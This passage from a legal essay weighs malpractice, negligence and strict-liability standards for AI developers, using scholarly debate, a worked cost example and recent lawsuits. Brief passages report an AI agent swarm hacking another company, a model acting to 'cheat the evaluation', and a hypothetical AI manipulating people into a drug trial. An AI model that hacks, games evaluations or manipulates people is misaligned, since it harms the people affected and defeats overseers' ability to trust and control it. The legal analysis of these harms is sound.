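Leaders of the field are also asking for restraint again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay, but questions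 whether the industry should police itself at all.

Choi's doubt about self-governance seems to apply here, but Amodei's distrust is only partial. He rejects a full pause and still believes responsible companies can lead others to adopt better practices. Choi's doubt is also in some tension with his view that deference is not a reward for prestige. If that view is right, distrust alone shouldn't disqualify AI developers from deference.

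A better reason for caution is that competition can lower the customary level of care. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Because the malpractice standard judges developers by custom, companies in such a race would also be lowering the legal standard that courts apply to them.

The case for professional status is stronger than it was in 2024, because AI developers now make more contestable judgments and far more people use what they build. A court that follows Choi could still keep strict liability, but it could no longer rely on AI being new and would have to explain why a service with over a billion weekly users is not essential.

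### Who would apply the test, and to how much of the work?

Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell, agrees with Choi that strict liability is preferable in the near term but finds his treatment of social need "slightly perfunctory". She also raises two problems with the test itself.

One problem is that the argument's conditions depend on vague words, such as "substantial" uncertainty and "essential" services. Negligence law is full of such words, but juries usually interpret them for one case at a time. Here, the judge chooses between reasonable and customary care, and that choice can become a precedent that later courts find hard to change. A ruling about today's AI could govern very different systems a few years later.

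Choi has a partial answer, because his theory allows an occupation to lose its professional status, as architecture did. But courts have hardly changed their position on programmers since 1992, so Crootof has good reason to worry. Judges could reduce the danger by limiting a ruling to the kind of work and the evidence before them. Tort law also varies by state, so a mistake in one state would not bind courts in the others.

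Crootof also argues that courts needn't apply one standard to everything a developer does. Even in medicine, she notes, a pharmacist who accidentally misfills a prescription may be held to ordinary care. Choi's verdict already allows for this by assigning different standards to the parts of AI work on which experts agree and the parts on which they disagree. Letting test data leak into the training data is a good candidate for ordinary care, since few experts would defend it and Choi cites Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 finding that such leakage is a leading cause of errors in machine learning. Deciding how strongly to reward a model for refusing risky requests is a better candidate for customary care.

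The division would be harder to apply in a real case. A misfilled prescription is a separate act with a visible result, but a model's harmful answer may depend on its data, hyperparameters and rewards together. The plaintiff might have to show which of these caused the harm before the judge could decide which standard applied.

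## What would each standard mean for an AI developer who is sued?

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a September 2024 essay for the legal and security site Lawfare, Choi goes through what a plaintiff would have to prove against an AI developer. He starts from ordinary reasonable care, the default standard.

Under a reasonable care standard, a court deciding breach would expect the same knowledge from an unpaid hobbyist as from a paid expert. Neither could plead ignorance of a common technique or would have to adopt research that few people use yet. The expected skill would vary with the job. A court might compare a model designer with someone who has a doctorate in machine learning, and a person who cleans training data with a high school or college graduate.

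Statutes could settle some questions, because courts can treat breaking a safety law as proof of negligence, as they do with traffic rules. Choi expects existing government guidance to help less. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists broad goals such as safety, fairness and privacy but leaves the thresholds to "human judgment". According to the framework, experts also lack agreed ways to measure these goals.

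Choi thinks customary care is "arguably" the better fit because of this lack of agreement. Developers build very different systems with fast-changing methods, so a single standard of reasonableness would be hard to work out. Under customary care, experts would still have to testify about what the industry does, and a developer who did something plainly unacceptable would lose. Choi suggests compiling a list of the worst AI practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity. Such a list would make it harder for a careless developer to find an expert willing to defend whatever it did.

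To prove causation, the plaintiff first has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Choi thinks this will often be easy, for example when a fully autonomous car drives into a highway barrier. Proving it is harder if the developer argues that extra safety measures wouldn't have prevented the crash. Developers will probably usually argue this, since the plaintiff's complaint is that the developer was careless, not merely that it used AI.

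The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. Courts have sometimes treated hijacking as foreseeable, so developers might fail if they argue that they couldn't foresee a malicious prompt. They have a better argument if somebody else retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. Choi is not persuaded that developers can avoid responsibility by claiming the model is an independent actor, because they chose to release a volatile system without proper controls.

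The plaintiff also needs an injury the law recognises. Bodily harm and property damage qualify, but emotional distress on its own often doesn't, and purely financial loss usually doesn't unless the defendant is a professional. Developers may invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers text an AI system generates itself.

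### Employees or professionals?

Choi foresees two paths. On the first, AI developers would remain ordinary employees, and their employers would share liability for carelessness at work. Companies would insure themselves and defend their staff. They might also try to avoid liability by hiring independent contractors to prepare data, or by relying more on outside code.

If courts treat developers as professionals, developers would probably need individual or group malpractice insurance. No insurer offered it in 2024, and Choi expected the first prices to be experimental. He accepts that licensing could also keep out casual makers of shoddy or malicious models. Making it easier for people already in the field to get licensed would limit the loss of workers.

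The second path suits a surgeon better than an engineer on a large team. A patient can usually identify the surgeon, but a chatbot's harmful answer may not result from any one engineer's judgment. Plaintiffs would probably still sue the company, which has more money and decided to release the model.

Choi ends the essay by arguing that fault "should be the default" for AI accountability. In *AI Malpractice*, published the same year, he preferred strict liability for now. He partly reconciles the two positions in the essay when he writes that strict liability should remain the preferred choice "for critics who worry that AI is not ready for public release". Choi sounds like one of those critics in *AI Malpractice*. On this reading, negligence is his normal rule, and strict liability is a temporary exception for a technology that society doesn't yet need.

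Choi's reasons are harder to reconcile. A common argument for strict liability is that it forces whoever knows most about a danger to use that knowledge. In the essay, Choi replies that this fails if developers don't know how to avoid harm at a reasonable cost, because liability then only punishes them. Yet *AI Malpractice* recommends strict liability while treating some harm as unavoidable even by competent developers. The remaining reason for strict liability is that developers who must pay for unavoidable harm will release less AI. Whether that is desirable depends on how much the AI is worth to everyone else.

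### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures and isn't Choi's. An AI service is worth $10 million to society, and the developer captures $3 million of that. The service has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5 million. A precaution costing $2 million would cut the chance to 4 per cent and the expected harm to $2 million.

The precaution costs $2 million and reduces expected harm by $3 million, so a jury that applied reasonable care accurately would require it. The developer would take it, keep $1 million and owe nothing if the harm happened anyway. Society would gain $6 million, which is the $10 million benefit minus $2 million for the precaution and $2 million in remaining expected harm. Customary care gives the same result if the developer's peers take the precaution. If they don't, the developer can skip it and keep $3 million,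 but society gains only 10 − 5 = $5 million, which is $1 million less than with the precaution.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm, whether or not it takes the precaution. Its total costs are $4 million with the precaution and $5 million without it, both more than the $3 million it captures. It therefore withdraws the service, and society loses the $6 million. The same thing happens if a jury blames the developer for every bad outcome, even if the judge has told the jury to apply reasonable care.

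Now suppose the service is worth only the $3 million that the developer captures. Even with the precaution, the service costs society $1 million more than it is worth, so withdrawing it is the right result.

| Rule | Developer's decision | Society's gain from a $10m service | Society's gain from a $3m service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care, accurately applied | Takes the precaution | $6m | −$1m |
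| Customary care, careful peers | Takes the precaution | $6m | −$1m |
| Customary care, lax peers | Skips the precaution | $5m | −$2m |
| Strict liability, or a jury that blames every bad outcome | Withdraws the service | $0 | $0 |

Social need matters in Choi's test because it helps a court judge whether losing the service would be worse than tolerating a lax custom. Uncertain science and unavoidable harm only give the court reason to fear that juries will blame careful developers. In the example, tolerating even a lax custom is $5 million better than having a jury that blames the developer for every bad outcome if the service is valuable to others, but $2 million worse if it isn't.

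Rebecca Crootof's review for Jotwell applies the two negligence standards to OpenAI. Criminals had used ChatGPT to write more convincing phishing emails, and it could produce misinformation and instructions for crimes. In March 2023, OpenAI had described these kinds of risk and its attempts to reduce them, so it could hardly call them unforeseeable. Under reasonable care, a jury could find the safeguards inadequate or decide that OpenAI shouldn't have released ChatGPT so widely. Under customary care, OpenAI could credibly argue that it wasn't liable because it was doing far more than most similar companies.

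Crootof is probably right that customary care would favour OpenAI, but her comparison depends on the industry having few norms for responsible release. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) wrote that best practices for safety were already emerging and that courts generally treat failure to follow such practices as strong evidence of negligence. As customs become firmer, companies that lag behind their peers will be vulnerable to negligence claims under either standard, while the most careful companies will benefit most from customary care.

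### The case for ordinary negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of ordinary negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. He argues that negligence accounts better than strict liability for benefits to people other than the developer. In the example above, those benefits are the $7 million that the developer doesn't capture and that isn't counted under strict liability.

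He also argues that only negligence is broad enough to cover all the main ways a developer might cause serious harm, according to a summary on The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute. A company might use a dangerous model internally, fail to protect its weights from thieves, give a working model to the wrong customer, or release it for anyone to copy. Products liability fits some of these cases badly because there may be no sale and no defect.

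Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. A jury could still consider whether the company contained the test carefully, even though nobody bought a product. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes a later, somewhat similar incident involving OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents hacked into another company, and quotes OpenAI's statement that a model had acted to "cheat the evaluation".

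Open releases are also a difficult case for Choi's approach, because a developer can more easily disclaim responsibility once other people have altered the model. Choi's CV lists a forthcoming article on the subject, *Open-Source AI, Open-Liability AI*, which he presented at two symposiums in early 2025.

Ramakrishnan wants judges to change negligence law in two ways. The first would let people recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human thief or fraudster would. The second is a "malfunction doctrine" that would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something like an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

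The malfunction doctrine would help plaintiffs who can't find out what happened inside a company, but it conflicts with Choi's malpractice standard, which usually requires expert testimony. It could also undermine Ramakrishnan's own position, because if juries usually inferred carelessness from the malfunction alone, developers would face something close to strict liability. Some valuable services would then disappear, as in the example. How well the doctrine worked would depend on whether juries listened to a developer's evidence that it had been careful.

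Ramakrishnan concedes that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. In Crootof's example, OpenAI's published account of ChatGPT's risks would help a plaintiff prove that the harms were foreseeable. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must also have the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

### The case for strict liability

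In *Your AI Breaks It?*, a Noema essay, Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understood.

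Weil says that if the best available safeguards aren't good enough, the responsible decision may be to wait. Negligence law gives a developer little reason to wait once it has followed best practices, whereas strict liability makes it pay for whatever harm remains. Under either a reasonable care or a customary care standard, the developer in the example can profit from the $3 million service even though it makes society poorer. If a jury could fault OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT too widely, as Crootof suggests, negligence law would give developers more reason to wait or limit a release, but Weil doubts that courts would usually let juries consider that question.

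Weil also answers the worry about losing valuable services. He argues that if AI is worth more than the harm it causes, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for that harm through higher prices. In the example, the developer could stay in business under strict liability by raising its share from $3 million to anything above $4 million. That works if paying customers receive most of the remaining $7 million, but not if the benefits go to people who never pay, such as patients helped by a discovery that other companies can copy. Weil and Ramakrishnan therefore disagree partly about who receives the benefits of AI, a factual question whose answer may differ from one service to another.

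Strict liability can also give developers too little reason to take precautions when they can't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose the developer in the example could pay at most $25 million of the $50 million harm. Under strict liability, the precaution would cut its expected payments from $2.5 million to $1 million. That $1.5 million saving is less than the precaution's $2 million cost, so the developer would skip it and keep selling the service. If courts applied the reasonable care standard accurately, taking the precaution would eliminate the full $2.5 million in expected payments, so the developer would take it.

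Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses to address catastrophes too large for any company or insurer to pay for. His example is an AI system that struggles to recruit volunteers for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk of a much larger disaster that the system's behaviour had revealed. The damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there were ten. Weil accepts that regulators may have to approve systems in advance if near misses turn out to be rare.

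Choi would replace strict liability with negligence once AI became essential, while Weil's argument for strict liability would still apply to an essential service if its developers couldn't make it safe. Courts may not adopt either version. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. One factor courts consider is whether the activity is unusual. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, but only a few companies develop the most powerful models, so the answer could depend on whether the court considers using AI or developing those models.

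### What courts have done so far

The most informative ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, breach of safety laws and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Tech Policy Press.

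In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, its founders and Google, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. Weil had written in 2024 that negligence was the only route to liability clearly available. The Florida ruling made products liability a realistic second route, although one trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

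No jury decided how much care the company owed. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

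Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and mentions high development costs. Anyone who won a large judgment against the company now might collect only part of it, whichever standard the court applied.

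*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* concerns legal work done with ChatGPT, whereas Choi's standard applies to the work of software developers. The insurer Nippon Life filed the suit in federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026, according to *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice?* (Brown, 2026). Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that she couldn't. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT agreed she had been "gaslit", after which she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 court filings, one with an invented citation. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence.

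OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, as shown by how it trained the model. The case was still pending in October 2026, when Kalish wrote about it. Brown thinks intent will be hard to prove and suggests products liability may be another route.

If Nippon won its licensing claim, that would establish that OpenAI practiced law without a license, but not that building AI is itself a profession. Professional status for AI developers might not help Nippon anyway. Its losses appear to be financial, and only a limited group of people can recover such losses from a professional. That group probably wouldn't include a client's opponent in court.

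In a California suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy similarly allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A court that accepted this might judge the schedule by doctors' customs, but it would still have to choose a standard for the engineers who trained and tested the model.

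Other recent suits rely on more familiar claims. In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A North Carolina couple brought a product liability suit over Google's Gemini on school laptops, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees that there was no duty, the standard of care won't matter.

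No court appears to have treated AI developers as professionals. Plaintiffs in death or bodily injury cases have little reason to ask a court to do so, since they can already sue in negligence and would rather have a jury that is free to reject industry custom. Developers who asked courts to defer to custom would put their contractual protections at risk. A plaintiff with a large financial loss and an unfavourable contract has the best reason to raise the question.

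The American Law Institute could influence judges before many of them have ruled on AI developers' liability. Choi has advised its project on civil liability for artificial intelligence since 2025. A proposal to make juries defer to AI developers' customs would conflict with the institute's recent approach to medical malpractice.
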